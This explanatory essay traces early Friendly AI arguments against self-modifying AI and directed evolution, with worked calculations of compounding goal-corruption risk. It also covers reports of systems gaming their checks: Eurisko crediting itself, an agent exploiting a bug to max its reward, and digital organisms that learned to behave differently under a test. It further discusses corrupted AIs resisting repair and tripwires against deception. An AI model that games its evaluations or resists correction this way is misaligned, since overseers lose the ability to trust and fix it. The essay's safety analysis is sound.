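# Probabilistic self-modification and genetic algorithms as unsafe routes to artificial general intelligence

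## What did early Friendly AI theory want to rule out?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits humanity by design and continues to do so as it improves itself. An AGI is a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of his writing there concerned methods he thought nobody should use to build an AGI, because they might produce a powerful mind whose goals nobody had chosen. One was to build a program that rewrites itself with no guarantee that its goals will survive. Another was evolutionary search, which varies many candidates and keeps those that score well.

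The warning is at its most compact in a list from 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, first said what Friendly AI requires. Its builders must keep a well-specified "abstract invariant" in place while the AI's goal system modifies itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. They must choose something good for the AI to do. And they must find a framework for the invariant that does not automatically kill everyone, which he called the hard part. He then turned to "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", under which he put four entries that read as alternatives:

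- Probe around in the space of AI designs, find a few things that work, and tack them together into something that improves itself recursively, each improvement making it better at finding the next. The builders need not understand why the parts work.
- Design a coherent system around self-modification that is "probabilistic in nature" and keeps no "invariant optimization target". His example is directed evolution, meaning evolutionary search in which people choose what selection favors.
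- Use a theory of intelligence good enough for the system to deduce, with a probability of about 100 percent, that each self-improvement preserves the invariant. Then pick an invariant that does not do what the programmer thinks it does.
- Brute-force the problem. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, keeps giving blind searchers more computing power, so they need less and less brilliance. More computing power, he added, does nothing for Friendly AI.

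People who rely on tinkering or brute force do not know what they are building. With the deductive theory, developers can keep an AI's goal fixed but may still choose a bad one. Yudkowsky's examples were an AI whose invariant is a reward button, which might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing reward, and an AI trained to make humans smile, which might fill it with tiny smiley faces. A team using directed evolution may fully understand its method and may produce a coherent AI, but nothing in the process keeps the goal fixed.

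### Self-modification without a fixed target

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, parameters or instructions, including the parts that make the changes. "Probabilistic" could just mean that the changes are random, but the contrast with the deductive theory suggests that it means each change carries some chance of altering the system's goals. It must be close to certain that the goal survives the change. On this reading, a program could generate its rewrites at random and still escape the warning if it adopted only those for which it could deduce that its goal would survive, while a program with no randomness would fall under the warning if it adopted rewrites that only seemed likely to preserve its goal. A chance of altering the goal that looks negligible for one rewrite may not stay negligible over thousands.

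The emphasis on rewriting comes from the kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a seed AI as one built to understand itself and repeatedly improve itself. He thought the most likely course was that a single seed AI would go from modest beginnings to far beyond human ability very quickly, and he advised designers to plan for this to take weeks or hours. If that is right, the programmers' original code will be long gone by the time the system is powerful, so each version has to pass on to the next whatever the programmers wanted to preserve.

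An invariant optimization target is a goal that an AI would pass on unchanged through every rewrite of itself. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could correct and that would still be stable under self-modification. He recalled in 2004 that one of his earliest worries was an AI with a constant utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), because such an AI would not let anyone correct a mistake in it. His own 2004 proposal gives the AI a fixed question, which is what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, but allows the answer to change. The resulting system could even replace itself with something else entirely if that is what humanity would want.

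### One turn of a genetic algorithm

Evolutionary search has a simpler mechanism. Its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, starts with a population of candidate solutions, each a string of symbols. A fitness function scores every candidate, and selection picks parents, favoring those with high scores. Crossover makes two children by cutting two parents at the same place and swapping their tails. Mutation randomly changes a few symbols. The children replace their parents, and the process repeats until a candidate is good enough or the search reaches its computing limit.

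Take strings of six bits, and let the fitness function count the ones, so that a perfect string scores 6. Suppose the population is 110100, 011011, 000100 and 101000. The scores are 3, 4, 1 and 2, which makes a total of 10 and an average of 2.5. One common selection rule gives each string a chance equal to its share of the total:

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4)

where f_i is the score of string i. The chances are therefore 30, 40, 10 and 20 percent at each draw. Say that four draws turn up 011011 twice and 110100 and 101000 once each. The weakest string, 000100, leaves no offspring, which happens to it about 66 percent of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). The algorithm pairs off the parents, picks a random cut for each pair, and flips each bit of the children with a probability of 1 in 24, or one flip per generation on average. Here the flip lands on the fourth bit of 110011.

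| Parents | Cut after | Children | After mutation | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011011 and 110100 | bit 3 | 011100, 110011 | 011100, 110111 | 3, 5 |
| 011011 and 101000 | bit 2 | 011000, 101011 | 011000, 101011 | 2, 4 |

The average has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best score from 4 to 5. The flip could just as easily have removed a one, but over many generations selection favors strings with more ones. No step required understanding why ones are good. The fitness function also measured only the number of ones. That is harmless for bit strings, but much less obviously so when the candidates are minds with goals of their own.

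### Where the two methods meet

The strings in the example never edited themselves. An outside program did all the cutting and copying, and people can run this sort of evolutionary search indefinitely without any self-modification. Self-modification also does not need a population. The standard early case is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that looked for useful rules of thumb and could alter its own rules. Yudkowsky regarded it as arguably the dawn of seed AI. Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first rules the program produced had reached nearly the highest possible worth, 999, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat's team eventually walled off a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Yudkowsky thought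 such a wall would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long run.

Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI with 1,000 units of computing power to use on improving itself, where testing each proposed change takes 10. It could put 990 units of thought into one change, 90 into each of ten changes, or 10 into each of fifty, or it could test a hundred blind mutations. In this example, careful redesign and blind evolution are two ends of one scale, which measures how much intelligence goes into each attempt. He expected thinking to work better as the system matured and as the component under revision got bigger, and near-blind mutation to be worthwhile only for something about the size of a sorting routine.

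An AI could also combine both methods by breeding its own successors. This is probably the best way to make sense of the 2004 list, which gives directed evolution as an example of self-modification. Evolving bit strings hardly counts as self-modification, but the description fits if the "system" is the AI together with the tournament it runs on copies of itself.

For safety, the important difference between deliberate self-improvement and directed evolution is how each preserves a feature of the AI's design. Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself deliberately must represent the feature in its model of itself, so that it can recognize changes that would damage the feature. Directed evolution can't rely on such a self-model, so the tournament must include a selection pressure that favors the feature. Otherwise, mutation will erode the feature whenever an alternative scores better.

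### A warning about success

In the 2004 list, ruling out a method meant that nobody should use it to build an AGI, because it might work, not because it would fail. Yudkowsky had made this point explicitly three years earlier. He imagined someone copying a basic AI, mutating the copies blindly and testing them on chess. He thought that with enough computing power, something like 10^25 operations per second, even this crude method might evolve a superintelligence, which would probably not be Friendly. He would use it only if self-replicating nanomachines were already consuming the Earth and people had nothing to lose.

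He thought evolution was an inefficient way to build an AI, but he warned against it for two reasons. First, evolutionary methods were popular in academia, and an evolutionary project might have ten times the funding and hardware of its nearest rival, enough to make up for weaker ideas. Second, more computing power lowers the intelligence people need to build an AI, but not the intelligence they need to invent a workable theory of Friendliness. Faster chips therefore help careless developers more than careful ones. In the 2004 version, he says more bluntly that any given dabbler will probably fail, but that there are many dabblers and the intelligence they need keeps falling.

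The argument depends on the premise that Friendliness is purely a problem of theory. If large experiments can teach people how goals form and change in a machine, computing power helps with Friendliness as well as with building AI, and the claim that it helps "not at all" is too strong. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for the premise beyond his own view of what kind of problem Friendliness was.

The prohibition still allowed some uses of evolutionary methods. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described neural networks and evolutionary computation as generic tools that people can train on any problem where improvement comes gradually enough for the computing power they have. Yudkowsky accepted using these tools to support the first stages of a larger AI, but he objected to treating them as a substitute for general intelligence.

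### From safeguards to a halt

By his own account, Yudkowsky made a philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen that led him to believe a Friendly AI needed only a powerful self-improving process that somebody would start and then let run. He didn't acknowledge that there was a problem until he was twenty.

*Creating Friendly AI* came soon after. Its discussion of directed evolution ends under a heading which declares that evolution is not safe, but the text is more permissive than the heading. Yudkowsky could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. Directed evolution might be made to work, though he rated it substantially less safe than self-modification, and he spelled out what a tolerable project would look like:

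- The starting AI already has a full Friendliness architecture, including the capacity to notice and repair its programmers' mistakes.
- Evolution acts on separate components and leaves the goal system alone.
- The training scenarios tell Friendly candidates apart from others.
- Survival and reproduction depend on performance at set tasks, with no real struggle to survive.
- Screening of each candidate's genes happens as early as possible.

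He said that a project of this kind "would probably work out okay" if the people running it understood the danger. He added that he had no obligation to defend it, since the Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolution.

He also supposed, for the sake of argument, that his opponents were right and breeding whole AIs was the only way to surpass human intelligence. A Friendly AI would then make a hundred copies of itself. The best twelve would mate in all seventy-eight combinations, and mutants of the top ten would help bring the population back to a hundred for the next round. He argued that Friendliness might survive this because each AI would want it to. The AIs could screen mutations in two layers. The first would use a tenth of their computing capacity and be strict enough to catch every expected failure on its own, and the second would use their full capacity. If any damaging mutation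 got past the first layer, they should abandon the whole format as unsafe. He thought it absurdly unlikely that a community of such AIs would accumulate enough undetected damage to fail catastrophically. He pointed out that humans evolved with nobody opposing the process and no access to their own source code, yet genuine altruists still occasionally appear among them.

This differs greatly from the 2004 list. The safeguards are statistical, making damage to the goals improbable and leaving a margin in case the estimate is wrong. Other parts of the 2001 work take the same approach, calling for Friendliness robust enough to survive radiation flipping bits in memory and any number of programming errors. No experiments support the proposed margins, which rest on a guess that most harmful mutations would be easy to spot and that those harder to spot would be increasingly rare.

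In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He was warning about bad engineering and did not yet treat copying evolution as a threat to human life. Natural selection adds a part only if it helps immediately, whereas a human designer can plan several parts together for a later gain.

Late that year, Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realized that they would have killed him and everyone else, as he recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Until then he had argued for pressing on at full speed and accepting some risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought he had been able to argue this only because he didn't know the rules, and so couldn't estimate the penalty for breaking them. He concluded that the only policy that could have saved his earlier self was "I will not proceed until I know positively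 that the ground is safe."

Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 was about the burden of proof for every route to AGI, and evolution was only a small part of it. The essay opens with him more or less persuading an admirer of evolutionary algorithms that finding the right fitness metric would not be enough. The change largely explains his harsher tone in 2004. A tournament with two layers of screening offers a high probability that goals survive, but someone who demands to know that a method is safe would presumably class it as probabilistic self-modification, along with the rest of directed evolution. The essay was written six years after the events it recalls, so it calls for some caution, but the 2004 paper supports it. Yudkowsky wrote there that he would trust no design until he saw it work, and only as far as he saw it work. The 2004 paper does not argue against directed evolution. He deliberately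 left out the technical side of Friendly AI, so the reasons have to come from elsewhere.

In the comments on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that the solution would take longer than the first powerful AGI, so the careful project was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at an outcome you do not know to be good. Legg's objection concerns what one project achieves by avoiding these methods when others use them, not whether the methods are dangerous. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated in 2001 that if computing power ever became so plentiful that directed evolution could outpace careful design, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

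## Why would small errors in self-rewriting add up to failure?

Yudkowsky left his reasons out of the 2004 paper, but he gave an important one in a 2013 comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post Kaj Sotala co-wrote early that year. The post urged the Singularity Institute to develop imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs alongside its theoretical work. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI had never been about perfect safety, and that its aim was to avoid a conditionally independent chance of damage to the goal system at each self-modification, because over a billion modifications "any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1".

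"Conditionally independent" here means that as long as the goal is intact, each rewrite is equally likely to damage it, regardless of what happened before. Yudkowsky thought a team that accepted such a risk was almost certain to fail, even if its odds looked reasonable at the start.

### Compounding a small risk

Let p be the chance that a single rewrite damages an intact goal. The goal survives the first rewrite with probability 1 − p. To survive two, it must get through the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − p). After n rewrites the chance of survival is

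S(n) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

where the approximation holds for small p. What matters is therefore the product pn, the risk per rewrite times the number of rewrites.

| Risk per rewrite | Survival after a thousand | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |
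| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.999% | 99.999% | 99% |

With a risk of one in a million per rewrite and a billion rewrites, the "practically zero" chance that the goal survives is a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. But Yudkowsky's "any" is too strong, because the risk of 1 in 100 billion in the last row is also conditionally independent, and the goal would very probably survive a billion rewrites at that risk. His argument applies when p is not much smaller than 1/n. That is still a serious problem for anyone who merely thinks a rewrite is probably safe, since people usually mean less than 99.999999999 percent by "probably".

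### Risks that rise or fall

The risk need not be the same each time. Write p_k for the chance that rewrite k damages the goal, given that the goal was intact before it. Then

S(n) = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If every p_k is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite. Since 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), S(n) is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than one half. The chance of failure in at least one of those later steps cannot exceed that total, so the goal has a better than even chance of surviving them all. There are only finitely many earlier steps, each with some chance of survival, so the whole product is above zero.

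Suppose p_k = 0.01/2^k, so that each rewrite is half as risky as the last. The risks add up to 0.01, and the goal has at least a 99 percent chance of lasting forever. Now suppose p_k = 0.01/k. The sum grows without limit, so the goal's chance of survival tends to zero, but this happens very slowly. After a billion rewrites the sum is only about 0.21, and the goal still has an 81 percent chance of being intact. The chance does not drop below one half until about 10^30 rewrites. No real system will run forever, so the total risk over the rewrites it will actually make is more useful to know than the limit.

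The risk of each rewrite could fall because a more capable system is better at checking its own changes, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2001 when he imagined a community of AIs screening their offspring for mutations. It could also rise, since later rewrites may involve bigger changes to less familiar code. If any source of error adds a fixed amount to each rewrite's risk, however small, the sum over endless rewrites is again infinite, and the goal is safe only while that amount times the number of rewrites stays small.

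### Shared causes of failure

The risks of separate rewrites are not independent when the same flaw could affect many of them. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its method of checking rewrites has a flaw. If it does, each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of damaging the goal. If it doesn't, no rewrite ever will. The goal then has a 90 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, because that is the chance that the method has no flaw. But the risk at the first rewrite is 0.1 percent, and someone who assumes that every rewrite carries that same risk independently will conclude that the goal has practically no chance of surviving.

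In this example, the team also learns from successful rewrites, provided it can tell whether the goal is intact. After a thousand rewrites without damage, the chance that the method has the flaw falls from 10 percent to about 5 in a million.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would make an AI nearly certain about every rewrite, so that the main remaining doubt would be whether the theory was right. He admitted in the same comment that this is "not 100% safe". The plan replaces a billion separate risks with one large risk shared by every rewrite. That is an advantage, but any safeguard, deductive or not, could have it if it either works for every rewrite or has a flaw that shows up early.

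### Repairing the damage

The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes that damage is permanent. Suppose instead that each step corrupts a sound system with probability p and repairs a corrupted one with probability r. If c is the chance that the system is corrupt now, the chance after one more step is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)p

Suppose each rewrite has probability p of corrupting a sound system and probability r of repairing a corrupt one. Over many rewrites, the probability that the system is corrupt settles at p/(p + r). If p is one in a million and r is one in a thousand, the system is corrupt about 0.1 percent of the time in the long run. If corruption is never repaired, r is zero and the long-run probability is 100 percent.

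Even at 0.1 percent of a billion steps, the system would be corrupt for a million steps, spread over about a thousand episodes that last a thousand rewrites on average. People could tolerate this if a corrupt system just worked badly until somebody fixed it. But if a single episode is enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, repair comes too late, and the chance of avoiding disaster is (1 − p)^n after all.

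A corrupt system might also resist repair. Suppose one corruption in a hundred produces a system that can block every later attempt to fix it. With p still one in a million, a billion rewrites would produce ten such cases on average, and the chance of having none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. So repair answers the accumulation argument only if damage does little harm before people fix it and almost never makes the system unfixable.

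*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that small errors would tend to shrink from one version of an AI to the next if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and helps with it. An ordinary agent that inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will probably pass the distortion on, and its successors may drift further. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what they are.

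The later essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract way to think about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what is wrong and devise a fix. They need the AI to be corrigible because an AI that isn't would generally have reasons to interfere. On that description, corrigibility keeps the AI from lowering the repair rate, but the rate itself depends on how well people find and understand faults.

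### How much error selection can correct

A population has another form of repair, since selection can remove damaged copies. Manfred Eigen, a German chemist, worked out in 1971 how much copying error this can withstand. Take a "master" sequence of L symbols that leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. If copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u, a copy is perfect with probability Q = (1 − u)^L. Suppose that masters make up a share x of the population. Ignoring the rare mutations that turn a mutant back into a master, their share in the next generation is σQx / (σx + 1 − x). It settles at

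x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

if σQ is greater than 1, and otherwise falls to zero. Since Q is roughly e^(−uL), the master survives when uL is less than about ln σ. This limit is Eigen's error threshold.

With 1,000 symbols and a threefold advantage, the threshold is about 1.1 errors per 1,000 symbols. If copying gets one symbol in 10,000 wrong, masters make up 86 percent of the population. At one in 1,000 they make up only 5 percent, and at two in 1,000 they disappear.

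Below the threshold, the master can persist indefinitely even though every act of copying might damage it. This is why some genes have hardly changed in billions of years, and it shows that constant errors do not always destroy information. But selection preserves only what affects fitness. If candidates with damaged goals score as well as candidates with sound ones, then σ is 1, ln σ is zero, and no error rate above zero is low enough. The goal will drift, meaning that chance changes accumulate because selection does not act on them. If damaged candidates score higher, selection will spread the damage.

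Selection can also make a program worse without any copying errors. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates that all pass an acceptance gate, the test a proposed self-modification must pass before the system keeps it. The gate counts, without error, how many tasks a program can solve within a time limit. For example, a program might be able to solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly, so that it scores 0. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another, so the score rises while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed falls. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only five tasks.

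Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss because slow solutions would then count. Their example proves that such a series can exist, but not how often real systems would follow one.

### Are computers reliable enough?

Living things cannot avoid copying errors, but Yudkowsky thought that computers might avoid nearly all of them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that code runs in the "almost perfectly deterministic environment of a computer chip". Programmers might therefore be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do and how it will rewrite itself, even though they can't guarantee that it will succeed. For example, they can't tell from inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that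 it searches for winning positions. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but when it modifies itself, it may have to make a million changes in a row without a single catastrophe.

Radiation and worn components sometimes flip bits in hardware. This is a good objection to perfect determinism, but ordinary engineering can largely deal with it. Suppose a system stores three copies of its goal, and each copy has a one in a million chance of a fault at every rewrite. After each rewrite, the system compares the copies and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. The goal is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same rewrite, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. The goal then has a 99.7 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, while a single copy would have almost no chance. This calculation assumes that faults are independent, so designers would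 have to prevent a single event from corrupting several copies.

A more serious limitation is that a reliable chip will execute a bad rewrite as accurately as a good one. If an AI adopts changes because they do well in tests, much of the risk comes from what the tests miss, and better hardware won't reduce it. Determinism gets the risk close to zero only if the AI can also work out beforehand what a change will do to its goal, most obviously through formal proof.

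Proofs can also be wrong, as Sotala and his co-author pointed out. In the comments, a cryptography research assistant described a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it for a thesis. This rules out certainty, which Yudkowsky hadn't claimed. If every rewrite depends on the same theory and the same proof checker, an error in either could affect every rewrite, but the probability of such an error does not grow with the number of rewrites. The objection is much stronger if each proof needs new assumptions about the hardware or the outside world, since each assumption adds another chance of error.

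### The dispute over "heuristic" safety

The 2013 post was mainly about what to do if the theory was not ready in time. Sotala and his co-author expected teams using imperfect, heuristic techniques to build an AGI before anyone who insisted on pure theory. Their example was OpenCog, an AGI project whose design they described as big and messy. They preferred a 40 percent chance of achieving 40 percent safety to a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying their figures gives 16 percent for the first option and 10 percent for the second.

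Yudkowsky rejected the estimate of a 40 percent chance of success. He said he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40 percent chance of working, and that he knew had none. He argued that someone content with such odds would never examine a design closely enough to see that the chance of doom was about 100 percent rather than 60.

Compounding supports Yudkowsky only if 40 percent is the chance that the first version of the AI behaves well, which is weak evidence of how the billionth will behave. If it is the chance that a safeguard works permanently, a billion rewrites do not reduce it. The first reading seems more natural for a safeguard that nobody understands well enough to predict how self-rewriting will affect it. But Yudkowsky did not calculate the risk for any actual design, so his figure of about 100 percent is also a judgment.

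The post's supporters suggested several ways to reduce the total risk, including the use of many fallible safeguards. Five layers that each miss one damaging rewrite in ten would reduce a risk of one in a million to one in 100 billion, which is low enough for a billion rewrites. This works only if the layers fail independently. If all five have the same blind spot, the risk falls to just one in ten million, and the AI is still practically certain to lose its goal over a billion rewrites. Shared causes of failure therefore weaken layered safeguards, even though they can make a long series of rewrites safer. Two commenters disagreed on this point. One said that two layers must be harder for an AI to beat than one of them alone, while the other expected a superhuman AI to find a weakness common to all the layers.

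Yudkowsky accepted extra layers as fallbacks, such as a tripwire that suspends the AI if it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. He thought this could reveal that an approach was unsafe while there was still time to abandon it, but he criticized developers who would patch the problem and declare the AI fixed. The tripwire would also have to survive the AI's rewrites, which would require the AI to prefer being suspended and examined to continuing its plans. He considered giving an AI that preference a hard open problem. Layers therefore work best against accidental damage in a system that is not trying to get around them.

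Another possibility is that an AI will make far fewer than a billion rewrites. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his comment where the billion comes from, and the 2010 paper refers to a million. If the risk per rewrite is one in a million, making a million rewrites instead of a billion raises the chance of survival from practically zero to 37 percent, and making only a thousand raises it to 99.9 percent. The count should also leave out changes that cannot affect the goal. But developers gain nothing by bundling a thousand small changes into one rewrite if it contains the same mistakes. Fewer rewrites reduce the risk if they bring fewer opportunities for damage, or if people use the extra time to check each change more carefully.

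People would have more time to repair errors in a slow takeoff, in which AI takes long enough to become superhuman for them to study it and respond. Sotala and his co-author suggested that early heuristic AGIs could help make later ones safe. They conceded that if a very fast takeoff was certain, pure theory might be the only option, even with little hope of finishing first. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. A slow takeoff makes repair more likely, but only as long as people can recognize damage and the AI lets them undo it.

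### Would an AI protect its own goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, however, argued that a capable AI would try to prevent errors in rewriting itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

He gave a short version of the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An AI that makes its algorithms more efficient will benefit for the rest of its existence, but if it subtly changes its goals by mistake, it may behave badly for just as long, judged by the standards it held before the change. For example, an agent that loves books could come to burn them. A system that can foresee this has a strong reason to study itself, make its goals explicit and think carefully before each rewrite. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that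 such systems would store their data redundantly, with error detection, and spread it over several locations.

Yudkowsky and colleagues made a similar argument using the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. They expected most utility functions to be stable in this way, as long as the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself.

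Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored form, for instance by rewarding the AI for setting it to zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the AI might deliberately add a desire for revenge, so that others know it will retaliate against an attack. In 2013 he added another exception, for systems that change their goals under duress, such as a defeated military AI that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

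Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then rates this outcome as perfect, while an agent that uses its current function leaves the bug alone because it predicts that it would stop trying to win at chess.

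Omohundro's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the risk per rewrite to fall as an AI understands itself better. The argument is much weaker early on, when the AI may be a collection of heuristics with no explicit goal to check. It also applies to whatever goal the AI has at the time. If an early rewrite damages the goal before the AI can notice, the AI will later have the same reason to protect the damaged version, including from the people trying to repair it.

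Nor is it enough for an agent to be almost perfectly rational. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. The agents discount the future, so that utility one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, which makes the most an agent can expect from any point onward 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, self-modification can cost it this much of the value still attainable at step t:

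min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an error of ε = 0.01, the most the agent can expect is a total discounted reward of 100. The error is one ten-thousandth of that, but after a little over 900 steps the agent could be losing everything. Discounting makes a disaster 900 steps away count for so little at the first step that an agent with this small imperfection might accept a modification that leads to it.

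In the model, self-modification does not increase how much an agent can lose if it optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, discount rate or set of beliefs about the world. Tětek and colleagues stress that the failure they describe is a worst case, and that not every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that no human operators can correct it.

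## Why does a fitness score not settle what an evolved mind wants?

The calculations so far estimate how long a system that starts with a sound goal will keep it. With evolutionary search, the problem starts earlier, because nobody gives the candidates a goal. People write a fitness function, and the search keeps candidates whose behavior scores well, without examining any goals behind that behavior. If several goals would produce the same high score, people can't determine from the score which one a candidate has.

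### Two agents with the same score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a maze in which an agent earns a point for reaching a door. During training, every door happens to be red. If nothing else in the maze is red, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will take the same routes and earn the same points. Their routes will differ once the doors are painted blue and a red object is placed elsewhere in the maze.

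| Maze | Door-seeker's score | Red-seeker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Red door, nothing else red | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, red object elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

The fitness function correctly rewards reaching doors, which is what the designers want, but it cannot distinguish between the two agents in the training mazes.

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of red-seekers and door-seekers, and agents leave offspring in proportion to their scores. If every training maze has a red door, selection doesn't change the balance. In a finite population without mutation, chance will eventually eliminate one kind, and each is equally likely to take over. If a fraction q of the mazes instead have a blue door and a red decoy, red-seekers average 1 − q points while door-seekers average 1, so each generation multiplies the ratio of red-seekers to door-seekers by 1 − q. With q at 2 percent, red-seekers fall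 from half the population to about 12 percent after a hundred generations and 0.2 percent after three hundred.

A few revealing tests can therefore do much to weed out the wrong goal, provided the designers know which feature to vary. But if red things are easier to spot than doors, red-seekers might arrive a little sooner and earn 1.01 points in the ordinary mazes. The ratio of red-seekers to door-seekers then changes by a factor of 1.01(1 − q) per generation, and red-seekers win unless q is above about 1 percent. With a blue door in one maze out of 200, they would grow from half the population to over 99 percent in a thousand generations, despite failing the blue-door mazes.

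Sometimes a test can't distinguish two goals at all. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants the lamp lit and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The ten-second delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection can't use this information because it acts only on what the agents do.

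People could try to look inside the candidates instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose algorithm has no access to applicants' race but still turns down black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor areas. If it is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, finding the reason may be nearly impossible. They argue that this difficulty is more serious with an AGI, which will face situations its engineers never imagined. Engineers cannot check its behavior in all of them, so they have to verify what it is trying to do.

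### Faulty scores and faulty lessons

Computer scientists who work with evolutionary search have many stories about candidates that scored well in ways nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted. In many of them, the fitness function rewarded the wrong thing.

Karl Sims, for example, wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted to travel farther. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which had no numbers out of order. In both cases the candidates did exactly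 what the score rewarded, and the researchers could fix the problem by changing the score. Lehman and colleagues think scoring mistakes like these are probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune used a sensible fitness score in an experiment meant to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They rewarded networks for eating food and punished them for eating poison, and they changed which objects were which every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. But they always presented food and poison alternately. The networks that did best had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could see. They ate after a punishment and abstained after a reward, which earned a perfect score until the researchers shuffled the order.

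Charles Ofria's digital organisms are closer to what worried Yudkowsky. Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then sometimes replicate faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

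Ofria's test was a kind of acceptance gate, and simple programs passed it without understanding its purpose. These cases don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and his co-authors chose them for being surprising. They also show little about goals, since a network that reverses its last choice has learned a bad rule but can hardly be said to want anything.

### The human case

Natural selection favored genes that made people leave more descendants, yet few people care how common their genes are, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people instead came to care about things like food, mating and community, which were correlated with reproduction in our ancestors' environments.

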